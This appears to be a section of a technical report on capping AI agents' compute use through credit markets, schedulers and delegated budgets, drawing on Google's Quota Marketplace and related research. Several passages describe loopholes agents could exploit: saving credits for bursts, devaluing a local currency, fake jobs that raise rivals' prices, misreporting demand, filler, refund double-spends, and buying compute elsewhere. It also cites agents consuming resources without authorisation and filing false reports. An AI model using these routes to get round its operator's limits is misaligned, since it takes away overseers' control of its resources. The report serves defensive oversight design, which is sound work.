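The auction in which agents ask for the item sets a maximum as a side effect. Each win costs at least 1.33 credits, so a group that starts with 100 credits can win only about 75 of 1,000 rounds. The whole population can win only about 750, so at least a quarter of the rounds go unused. A group could still win all 75 of its rounds in a row.

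### Jobs that hold chips for many rounds

An agent that can reserve chips for several rounds can lock in a low price before it rises. Suppose a chip-hour costs 0.1 credits at night and 1 credit by day. An agent that can reserve chips for 24 hours at the night price gets daytime hours at a tenth of the daytime price. Even a strict limit on spending per round doesn't prevent this if the operator checks it only when the reservation starts.

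*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) addresses this problem in an auction for shared scientific equipment, where some experiments can't stop halfway. The auction sets a reserve price of $r$ credits per round on any request for more than one round. With $T$ rounds and $T$ credits in total, an agent with a share $\alpha$ of the credits can use the equipment for at most $\alpha T/r$ rounds if all its requests are for more than one round. The other agents together can hold it for at most $T/r$ rounds at or above the reserve price.

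The best reserve price for protecting agents is 2, which guarantees each of them half its ideal utility. Banerjee and colleagues proved that no mechanism without money can guarantee everyone more when jobs last many rounds. At that price, a group with 10% of the credits could hold the equipment for at most 5% of the rounds through long reservations. The reserve price doesn't apply to single rounds, so the group could still win those for less. If it did apply, the 1,000 credits in the earlier example would buy at most 500 of the 1,000 rounds.

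An operator of a compute pool could instead charge for each hour of a reservation at that hour's price, and count the charge against the spending limit when the hour arrives. A job might then stop partway through because its owner runs out of credits. For jobs that can't be interrupted, the operator could make the owner set aside enough credits at the start to pay a reserve price for every hour.

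Prices also have to change as agents arrive. Jalota and Ye (2023), in *Stochastic Online Fisher Markets*, studied buyers who arrive one at a time, with budgets and linear utilities drawn at random. They proved that any fixed set of prices either loses efficiency or exceeds capacity by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of buyers. This holds even if the operator knows the distribution of buyers in advance and sets the prices that would be right on average.

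If supply grows with the number of buyers, the error shrinks as a fraction of the pool. It could still matter in a small pool, where a group that buys early at too low a price leaves less for later buyers. Jalota and Ye also give a rule that adjusts prices after each purchase, using only what buyers bought. Its errors grow no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, even though it starts with no information about the buyers. If the operator knows the distribution and there are finitely many types of buyer, a more elaborate rule keeps excess demand below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of buyers.

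### Karma economies

In a karma economy, the credits that users spend go back to the users. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) gives the example of two drivers who meet at an intersection with 9 credits each. The driver in a hurry bids 6 and goes first, while the other bids 2 and keeps their credits for a day when they are in a hurry. Users can't trade credits with each other.

In the version that Elokda and colleagues describe, each user has a fixed weight $w_i$. After every round, the operator adds up all the payments and returns them in proportion to the weights. If $k_{i,t}$ is user $i$'s balance in round $t$ and $p_{i,t}$ is its payment, then

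$$k_{i,t+1} = k_{i,t} - p_{i,t} + \frac{w_i}{\sum_h w_h} \sum_h p_{h,t}.$$

In a karma economy, the total number of credits never changes. The group's income depends on everyone's spending, and every credit it saves is one that outsiders don't have. With a fresh budget, the operator issues new credits each round, and the group gets the same number regardless of what anyone spent in the previous round.

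Suppose 1,000 credits circulate in a compute pool with one chip type. The group has 100 of them and 10% of the total weight, and outsiders spend a tenth of their balance each round. If the group does the same, it gets 10% of the machines and nobody's balance changes. If it saves for nine rounds, its balance rises to 178 credits and the outsiders' balance falls from 900 to 822. In the tenth round, it can spend all 178 while the outsiders spend 82, and take 68% of the machines.

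The group then gets back only 26 of the 260 credits spent in that round, and the outsiders get the rest, so the group has to wait much longer before it can repeat the burst. Karma thus limits each user's spending to its share of the returned credits on average over the long run, with no separate limit for any single round. Elokda and colleagues show that under certain conditions the equilibrium maximises Nash social welfare over the long run, so users with urgent needs at different times take turns.

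The average can also fail to restrain a group with unusual needs. Elokda and colleagues note that if most users prefer one resource and a small minority wants only another, the second may be so cheap that the minority always gets it and still gains credits. In a compute pool, a group that runs on old chips might receive 10 credits a round and pay only 2 for all it needs. It could save the other 8 and spend them later on new chips. As a remedy, Elokda and colleagues mention a maximum balance, above which a user receives no more credits. This also limits bursts.

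How AI agents would behave in such a market is also uncertain. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) models users who plan ahead and proves that a stable pattern of bidding exists. It leaves open how users could learn to bid well from repeated play.

### Credits for lending compute

Some pools belong to their users, who each contribute machines. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) ask how such a pool should treat a user who lends machines now and needs them later. In their example, three users contribute one machine each. Users 1 and 2 want two machines in each of three rounds. User 3 wants none in the first two rounds and six in the third.

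A common rule divides each round's machines as equally as demand allows, regardless of earlier rounds. Under this rule, users 1 and 2 each get 1.5 machines in each of the first two rounds and one in the third, for a total of four each. User 3 gets only one machine in total, although all three users wanted the same number overall and user 3 lent out its machine twice.

Under what Zahedi and Freeman call credit fairness, user 3 earns two credits by lending, so in the last round it has a prior claim to its own machine and the two it is owed. It gets all three machines in the pool that round, and each user ends up with three machines in total. This is fair on average, but in the last round a user who contributed a third of the machines holds all of them. An operator who limits the group's share at each moment would have to limit how fast the group can collect what it is owed.

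Credits for lending also give users a reason to misstate their demand. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats all users alike can simultaneously be credit fair, give every useful machine to someone who wants it, and make honest reporting each user's best strategy. Their own rule, LendRecoup, drops the last requirement. Users can't gain in the current round by lying, but they may gain in later ones, so the rule is weak protection against agents that plan ahead.

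A debt owed in machines is harder to exploit than income from sales. Under credit fairness, a user that lends one machine for a round can earn at most one credit, whatever preferences it reports. If users sell at market prices instead, their reports can change how much they earn.

### When agents earn their budgets

If agents can sell compute or services for credits, the market becomes an exchange economy. An agent's budget is then the value of what it brings to sell, $B_i = \sum_j p_j e_{ij}$, where $e_{ij}$ is the amount of good $j$ it owns, so a false report that changes prices also changes the budget. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* shows that this removes the upper limit on the incentive ratio.

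Its Leontief example has two agents and two goods, which can stand for chips and memory. Agent 1 owns 99% of the chips and 1% of the memory, and agent 2 owns the rest. Each agent needs the same fraction of the total chips as of the total memory. Whatever the prices, each agent buys equal fractions of both goods and together they buy the whole supply, so every pair of positive prices is an equilibrium.

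If all the chips together cost a hundredth as much as all the memory, agent 1 can buy only about 2% of each. If the chips and the memory cost the same in total, it can buy 50% of each, about 25 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as agent 1's share of the memory and the relative price of chips both approach zero.

Agent 1 gives the same report in both cases, however. The incentive ratio compares the best equilibrium after a false report with the worst one after an honest report, so this example measures the effect of the operator's choice of equilibrium. With a small change to the example, the gain comes from a lie. Suppose agent 1 really needs 0.99% of the chips for every 1% of the memory. Some chips are then left over, so their price falls to zero, and agent 1 has only its memory to sell. It gets 1% of the memory and does 1% of the work it could do with the whole pool.

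If agent 1 instead claims to need 1% of the chips for every 0.99% of the memory, some memory is left over and its price falls to zero. Chips are then the only good with a price, and agent 1 owns nearly all of them, so it gets 99% of the chips and 98% of the memory. Misstating its needs by about 2% lets it do 98 times as much work.

The same lie doesn't help agent 1 in a Fisher market. If each agent has a fixed budget of 50 credits, agent 1 can do 50% of the possible work when it is honest and 49.5% when it lies. The lie moves prices in both markets, but it makes agent 1 richer only in the exchange economy.

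A second example in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* uses Cobb-Douglas utilities, and the gain from lying is more sensitive to the exact lie. Agent 1 owns all the chips and wants to spend half its income on each good. Agent 2 owns all the memory and spends, say, 2% of its income on chips. If agent 1 claims to have no use for memory, the price of memory falls to zero, agent 2 can't afford anything, and agent 1 can end up with both goods. Its utility rises tenfold. But if it claims to want to spend 99% of its income on chips, its utility rises by only 41%, because agent 2 can still sell its memory.

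The bounds are tighter if every agent owns some of every good and at least one agent wants each good. With Cobb-Douglas utilities, the incentive ratio is then at most the number of goods, and with two goods it is 1.445, the same as in a Fisher market. A compute market would rarely meet the ownership condition, because an agent that sells code or data analysis may own no chips.

The group can also raise its budget without lying, by selling to outsiders. If it earns 20 credits a round for its code, it has 30 of the 100 credits instead of 10 and can take 30% of the machines.

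### What a standing limit requires

The operator can check these conditions in the credit accounts. Let $M_t$ be the group's balance at the start of round $t$, $E_t$ its spending, $G_t$ the credits the operator issues to it and $R_t$ the credits it receives from anyone else. Then

$$M_{t+1} = M_t - E_t + G_t + R_t.$$

Since the balance can't go below zero, the group's total spending over $T$ rounds is at most its opening balance plus everything it receives:

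$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t \;\le\; M_1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t.$$

The operator controls the opening balance and $G_t$, but not $R_t$, which grows when the group sells services, receives gifts or buys credits with money. A standing limit therefore requires $R_t$ to be zero in every round, which means that budgets come from outside the market and nobody can exchange credits for money, goods or services. This limits the group's average spending. To limit its spending at each moment as well, the operator needs credits that expire, a balance limit or a spending limit. Limiting compute also requires a reserve price or a quota that keeps up with growth in the pool.

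In a karma economy, returning credits to users by fixed weights keeps the limit in force, because a group of AI agents can't increase its share of the returned credits by selling anything. The limit can weaken if the operator gives more weight to users who do more work for others, since the agents could then gain a larger share by working more.

An operator can make the same mistake with ordinary budgets. If it raises the budgets of the agents that completed the most useful work last quarter, the group earns credits from the operator instead of the market. If the group starts with 10 credits and gets 10% more each quarter while outsiders stay at 90, it has 21 credits after two years, enough for 19% of the machines, even if nobody decided to raise its limit.

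## Running and enforcing the market: Google's system for AI training chips

Google's market for AI training chips is the closest working example of a standing limit of this kind, although Google built it to share out scarce chips rather than to restrain anyone. According to *Quota Marketplace*, several thousand people use it every day, and it has allocated several billion chip-hours. The buyers are teams of employees, and Google sets the total purchasing power of the business unit each team belongs to. An operator could treat a group of AI agents as one such unit.

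### Weights for units and credits for teams

In Google's older system, administrators assign chips to business units and teams every quarter or half-year, after long negotiations. The market leaves people with two decisions. Company-level administrators give each unit a market weight, which is its total purchasing power. Administrators inside the unit then give each team an income in credits. These credits are the unit's own currency, and the unit can issue as many as it likes. If unit $k$ has weight $W_k$ and issues $C_k$ credits a minute, each of its credits is worth

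$$\frac{W_k}{C_k}$$

standard credits when its teams bid against other units.

Suppose AI agents make up one unit with a weight of 20, and everyone else belongs to a unit with a weight of 80. The agents' unit issues 200 credits a minute, 120 to team 1 and 80 to team 2. Each credit is then worth 0.1 standard credits, so the teams can spend 12 and 8. If the unit doubles both incomes, each credit is worth 0.05, and the teams can still spend 12 and 8. If it instead doubles only team 1's income, the teams can spend 15 and 5, which moves purchasing power between them but leaves the total at 20.

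The market weight therefore works as a group budget. A unit that starts a thousand more agents, or issues a thousand times as many credits, only divides the same weight of 20 into smaller pieces. Only someone outside the unit can decide to raise the total.

A business unit's weight fixes how much purchasing power it receives each minute, but teams can save, so the unit's spending can vary. Units pay real money for the purchasing power Google assigns them, which gives them a reason not to ask for more than they need. But a group of agents with its own revenue could use the same arrangement to buy a higher limit, so an operator who copied Google's design would have to set the group's weight without regard to what the group can pay.

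### From a queued job to a quota

The market turns credits into a quota, which here means the number of chips a team may use until the next calculation. It works in five steps:

1. A user starts a job and places it in the team's queue.
2. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost, and produces one bid $b_i$ and one demand $d_i$ for each chip type the team wants. Users can set a maximum price for a job, but most rely on the default settings.
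3. About once a minute, the market finds the price $p$ at which demand equals supply for each chip type.
4. Each team gets a quota of $x_i = \min(d_i,\, b_i/p)$ chips, and the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, places the team's jobs.
5. Every five minutes, a separate routine pays out income and charges teams for the chips their jobs actually occupied.

The table shows one calculation for a pool of 100 chips, with bids in standard credits. Teams 1 and 2 belong to the agents' unit.

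| Team | Bid | Chips wanted | Chips at a price of 1 | Chips at a price of 0.8 | Charge at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 52 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 35.2 |
| 4 | 28 | 60 | 28 | 35 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 90 | 100 | 80 |

At a price of 1, ten chips would go unused, so the price falls to 0.8. The agents' unit gets 21 chips with 20% of the purchasing power, because team 3 wants fewer chips than its budget could buy.

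A simple search can find this price because the bidder divides each team's credits among the chip types beforehand, so each type has its own single-good market.

The calculation treats chips as divisible, but a job that needs 64 chips may need them in a connected block, four chips along each side. In about 1% of cases, a team has enough quota but the free chips do not form the right shape. In about 10% of cases, jobs compete for chips at the location where they have to run, because the market sets one worldwide quota for each chip type. Google accepted this contention because separate markets for each location had volatile prices. Neither problem lets a team exceed its quota, but both leave chips free for other jobs.

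### Occupancy and filler

Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in Google's market and 75% in a conventional pool with fixed allocations. The two pools differed more in their use of filler, meaning low-priority jobs that run without a quota on whatever chips are free. Filler occupied 5.7% of the market and 33.5% of the conventional pool. If the filler figures are fractions of all chips, jobs with a quota occupied about 87% of the market and 42% of the conventional pool.

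This comparison has several weaknesses. Google did not assign teams to the two pools at random, so the pools may have had different kinds of work. The market is designed for training jobs that can stop and restart, which makes gaps easier to fill. Filler also falls partly by definition, because the market keeps moving quota to teams with jobs waiting, so a job that runs within quota there might have counted as filler under a fixed allocation. Finally, an occupied chip is not necessarily doing useful work.

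*Quota Marketplace* does not report how much compute each business unit received relative to its weight, which is the more important gap for a limit on AI agents. The results are good evidence that a credit market can run at this scale and keep chips busy, but not that it holds a unit to its share.

### Credits or chip-hours

*Quota Marketplace* argues against the simpler design of giving each team a number of chip-hours and letting it choose when to use them. In its example, four teams share four chips for four rounds. Team 1 wants all the chips in the first round and none later, while the others want all the chips in every round.

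A chip-hour rule has no information about later demand, so it splits the first round evenly and gives team 1 one chip, even though team 1 will need nothing later. In the market, team 1 spends all its credits in the first round. The others do better by saving theirs for later rounds, when there is less competition, and every team ends up with four chip-hours. This outcome requires teams to predict their own needs and future prices reasonably well.

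Chip-hours also don't measure how much a team values a particular hour. If two teams request the same chips in both of two rounds, but each has urgent work in a different round, the rule splits the chips equally in both rounds because the requests are identical, even though each team could have had all the chips in its urgent round. With credits, each team can spend more in the round it cares about.

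These are good reasons to prefer credits for sharing compute fairly and efficiently. But the same credits buy more compute when prices fall, while a budget of 100 chip-hours stays at 100 chip-hours even if the pool doubles. An operator who wants to cap a group's total compute use may therefore prefer to give that group chip-hours, even if everyone else has credits.

### Limits on sudden spending

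Two safeguards stop teams from saving credits and then flooding the market. One is that a team may place a bid only if it could keep spending at that rate for the next 120 minutes. Suppose a team earns 1 credit a minute and has saved 600. If its future income counts toward the limit, it has 720 credits to spend over the two hours, so it can bid at most 6 a minute.

This rule mainly keeps prices stable and does little to stop teams from saving up for larger bids. After ten days without spending, the same team would have 14,400 credits and could bid 121 a minute.

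The other safeguard caps each team's bid at a multiple of its income, regardless of its savings. If the multiple is 3, a team that earns 1 credit a minute can never bid more than 3 credits a minute. With that multiple, the agents' unit could spend 60 credits a minute against 80 from everyone else and take 43% of a single chip type. With a multiple of 1, it could take 20%.

*Quota Marketplace* lists this multiple among the settings that users can adjust. That may be fine for employees who want to control their own spending, but an operator who relies on the cap would have to set the multiple and prevent agents from changing it.

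### Two ways to game the market

Google's engineers describe two weaknesses that a hostile participant could exploit. One is that a unit with its own local currency can make its savings worth more by issuing fewer credits. Suppose the agents' unit issues 200 credits a minute, worth 0.1 standard credits each, and saves 2,000 of them. Those savings are worth 200 standard credits, or ten minutes of the unit's purchasing power. If the unit then issues only 20 credits a minute, every credit, including those it saved, is worth 1 standard credit. The savings are now worth 2,000 standard credits, or 100 minutes of purchasing power, although nobody raised the unit's weight.

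Google could record the exchange rate at which each credit was issued, or reduce old balances when the rate rises. Its engineers dislike both options because credits of different values are confusing and shrinking balances would cause complaints. These objections matter less when the account holders are AI agents. An operator could also avoid the problem by issuing the group standard credits from the start.

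The other weakness is that bids affect prices even if their jobs never run, but teams pay only for the chips their jobs occupy. Someone could queue a job that will probably never start because it needs every chip of one type at one location, and program it to fail immediately if it does start.

In the example with four teams, suppose team 2 adds a fake job that needs 100 chips. Its bid is still 8 credits, but its demand is no longer limited to six chips, so the price rises from 0.8 to 0.86. Team 2 pays 0.3 credits a minute more for the six chips it really uses. Team 3 pays 2.5 credits a minute more for its 44 chips, or about 3,600 a day, and team 4 loses two chips. A team that kept this up could drain other teams' savings before a period when it wanted more compute for itself.

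Charging teams for their quota would stop the free riding, but a team would sometimes pay for chips it could not use, for example because the chips were in the wrong place. *Quota Marketplace* also considers charging each job for the value that other jobs lose because of it. Every job would then have a different price, which users would find hard to follow.

Google has been able to tolerate these weaknesses partly because company policy forbids users from intentionally disrupting others. The theorems in *Quota Marketplace* also assume that no team is large enough to move prices much. An operator cannot count on either condition with a large group of AI agents, so Google's experience is weak evidence of how well the market would work with agents that look for loopholes.

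### Chips that a unit already owns

Some business units own chips that they bought before the market existed, and they have first use of them. Let $s_k$ be the number of chips that unit $k$ owns, $z_k$ the number it buys from the shared pool, and $p_*$ the price in the shared pool. The unit charges its teams an internal price $p_k$ that brings in exactly what it pays for the shared chips:

$$p_k\,(s_k+z_k) = p_*\,z_k.$$

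The unit's own chips cost it nothing, so its internal price is lower than the shared price. An example from Deng and colleagues shows how this makes the budget a looser cap on the unit's share of chips. The shared pool has 10 chips, and the market has 5 credits. The unit has 3 credits and owns 6 chips outside the pool, while an outside team has the other 2 credits. The shared price is 0.5 credits per chip, so the unit buys 6 chips and the outside team buys 4. Including its own chips, the unit has 12 of the 16 chips, or 75%, with 60% of the credits.

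If the unit also had to pay the market price for its own chips, all 16 chips would cost 0.31 credits each, and the unit would get 9.6 of them, exactly 60%. An operator who wants the weight to limit everything a group uses should therefore charge the group for chips it owns or subtract those chips from its limit. If the group already owns more chips than the limit allows, no budget can bring it under the limit.

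Ownership is also one reason Deng and colleagues could not use the Eisenberg-Gale programme. That programme has one multiplier for each good, and so one price for everybody. Here, the same chip costs 0.5 credits in the shared pool and 0.25 inside the unit. The unit's price depends on the shared price, which comes from a separate calculation. Deng and colleagues therefore work down the organisation chart from the company to its units and teams, solving a new optimisation problem at each step. They repeat the whole process with lower virtual budgets when teams want fewer chips than their budgets can buy.

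The model also covers jobs that can run on more than one kind of chip. Suppose locations A and B have 10 chips each. Teams spend 10 credits on jobs that must run at A, 30 on jobs that must run at B, and 10 on jobs that can run at either. The flexible jobs go to A, where the price is 2 credits per chip, compared with 3 at B. Ten credits buy five chips for a flexible job and 3.3 for a job tied to B. A group of agents that can move its work easily will therefore tend to get more chips for the same budget.

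According to Deng and colleagues, the deployed market handles such conversions with a simple method that has no proven guarantees. They prove that their own method always reaches a solution, and that each team's number of chips is the same in every solution. An auditor who repeats the calculation should therefore get the same allocation, up to rounding, and can treat any larger difference as an error or a sign of tampering.

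### The scheduler has to refuse work

Google's market originally sent quotas to a separate scheduler, the software that starts and stops jobs, and depended on it to enforce them. Google has since moved part of the scheduling into the market, but a quota still limits a group only if some software rejects the group's jobs once the quota is used up.

Many schedulers are designed to let users exceed their quotas when chips are free, so a quota guarantees a minimum but does not set a maximum. *Google Borg* (2017), a set of notes on Google's cluster manager, explains that jobs at the lowest priority have unlimited quota, although they may have to wait. NVIDIA's *Over Quota, Fairness and Preemption* shows how teams can use free chips beyond their quotas. Runway's *No Idle GPUs* describes a system at an AI company that lends out idle reserved chips and takes them back when their owners need them.

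This is a sensible way to keep chips busy, but it can let a group exceed its cap. A group with a quota of 20% of the chips would have nearly 26% if it also ran all the filler in Google's market. In a pool with as much filler as Google's conventional pool, it would have more than half.

Some schedulers already have the controls an operator would need. Kueue, an open-source system for managing job queues, reserves quota for a job before letting it start. Teams can borrow each other's unused quota, but the operator can limit how much. In an example from Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas*, a team has a quota of nine processors and may borrow six more, so it can use up to 15. To make the quota a firm limit, the operator would set the borrowing limit to zero and keep the team's jobs out of the filler queue.

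If quotas change every minute, the scheduler has to check jobs while they run as well as when they start. When prices rise and a group's quota falls from 21 chips to 15, the scheduler has to stop jobs on six chips. Google's market interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed allocations do. If the operator exempts long jobs from interruption, a group can keep its old quota for as long as those jobs run.

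The operator also needs a rule for outages. If Google's market fails, the scheduler keeps using the last valid quotas and relies more on filler. This avoids a shutdown, but a group with a high quota when the market failed would keep it and could also get more filler.

### Compute from elsewhere

The scheduler can refuse only work submitted to it, so it can't limit the compute that agents get elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that even researchers at Google have to wait in line for compute. Agents facing the same wait would have a reason to look for other sources, and buying compute may become easier. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* describes plans for a financial marketplace for chip time, which one of the people behind it sees as a bazaar for AI agents.

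An agent with money and internet access could buy computing power in such a marketplace without spending any credits. Credits can't prevent those purchases, so the operator would have to block them by controlling the agent's payment accounts, cloud credentials and network access.

The problem is harder when no single operator controls the chips. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) study agents that buy services from several operators, such as a city that runs its own computers and a cloud provider. They cite research in which autonomous agents consumed resources without authorisation and made false reports. Their market combines prices with fixed upper bounds on each service, which depend on trust, location and policy. But a bound on each service does not limit a group's total across all of them. To limit the total, the operators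 would have to share usage records or charge the group's use to one common account.

### Passing a budget to sub-agents

An agent often divides its work among sub-agents, which may start sub-agents of their own. All of them have to draw on the original budget. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a written specification for each agent that states its task, its resource limits, its deadline and what counts as success. An agent can issue such contracts to others, but only out of its own budget. If agent $j$ uses $c_j$ of a resource and the original budget is $B$, the rule is

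$$\sum_j c_j \le B.$$

For example, an agent with 20 credits might keep 5 and give 8 and 7 to two sub-agents. The one with 8 can divide its credits again but can't create more. If every agent follows this rule, the total never exceeds 20, however many sub-agents there are. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for unexpected needs, and they return a finished agent's unused budget to a common pool.

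Each agent gets a prompt showing how much of its limit is left, which helps it plan but does not enforce the limit. A separate monitor counts what the agent uses after each action and stops it when it reaches the limit. The monitor cannot count the tokens used by a call to a language model until the call ends, so one large call can still take the agent over its limit.

Ye and Tan tested the contracts in four experiments with small Gemini models:

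- Two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, they used 90% fewer tokens on average than with no token limit and up to six rounds. They solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant.
- Three agents researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. The budgets passed to them never added up to more than the total.
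- Agents solved 50 logic puzzles under three contracts with different time limits and amounts of reasoning. The success rate rose from 70% under the tightest contract to 86% under the loosest.
- Agents wrote messages for 24 crisis scenarios. Those with a quality target and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant loss of quality.

The research experiment is the most directly relevant to a cap, and it shows that dividing a budget correctly does not guarantee that spending stays within it. In one run, the monitor stopped an agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000. The three agents' budgets could total at most 100,000. If the other two agents had spent the remaining 60,000, the total would have been 116,000, even though the budget was divided according to the rules.

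The programming experiment is weaker evidence for token budgets in particular, because the agents with contracts also had fewer rounds and different prompts. None of the experiments involved agents trying to get around their limits.

### Spending the same credit twice

Sub-agents that work at the same time can overspend even when each checks the balance first. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 reported cases of AI agents going over budget and reproduced one common cause. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that used 23 units. In all 30 trials, all three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so together they used 69.

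It never happened when each sub-agent, before making its call, had to reserve the most the call was likely to use, 31 units. Only one reservation fitted in the 60-unit budget, so the other two sub-agents had to stop. Splitting the budget in advance also prevented it. A 60-unit budget gave each sub-agent 20, too little to start, but with 100 units each got 33 and all three finished, again using 69 units in total.

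Reserving in advance also handles the expensive calls that Ye and Tan's monitor can't stop, as long as the estimate is high enough. But it leaves much of the budget unused for a while. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. The method is unreliable for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit does not cover. Khan's count also depends on providers reporting usage truthfully.

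Chip time is easier to control than tokens. An operator that gives an agent 10 chips for five minutes knows in advance that the agent can use at most 50 chip-minutes, and the scheduler can take the chips back. This is a reason to enforce the main limit on chips where possible and to use token budgets to divide that limit among sub-agents.

Refunds create another risk. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a parent agent has two credits and gives one each to sub-agents A and B. B spends its credit. A sends a paid request, but the reply gets lost. The parent's software concludes that A has failed and refunds A's credit, which B then spends. A's original request then goes through, so the agents have made three purchases with two credits.

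Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the credit reserved until a trusted gateway confirms what happened to the request. If nobody can find out, the credit is lost for good. Agents can ask to spend credits, but only the operator's software can create, charge or refund them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly has the operator's software track a budget that can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next.

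### What an auditor should check

Google stores the inputs and outputs of every price calculation and can run any of them again. An auditor with the same access can confirm that the market calculated prices and quotas correctly, but has to check the inputs separately. For a limit on a group of agents, the main checks are:

- Every agent in the group, including sub-agents, draws on the group's account.
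- The group's weight and the multiple that caps its bids have changed only by a recorded decision from someone outside the group.
- The group's balance equals its opening balance plus the credits the operator issued, minus charges. No credits came from anyone else, and old credits did not gain value when the group issued fewer new ones.
- A sample of past price calculations gives the same quotas when the auditor runs them again.
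- The chips the group occupied, according to the machines' own logs, never exceeded its quota. This count includes filler, borrowed chips, chips the group owns, and jobs that ran on outsiders' accounts.
- Jobs that raised prices usually ran when they got the chips they asked for.
- The operator's software refunded a charge only after confirming that the work had not run.
- The group's payment records, cloud accounts and network traffic show no compute bought elsewhere.
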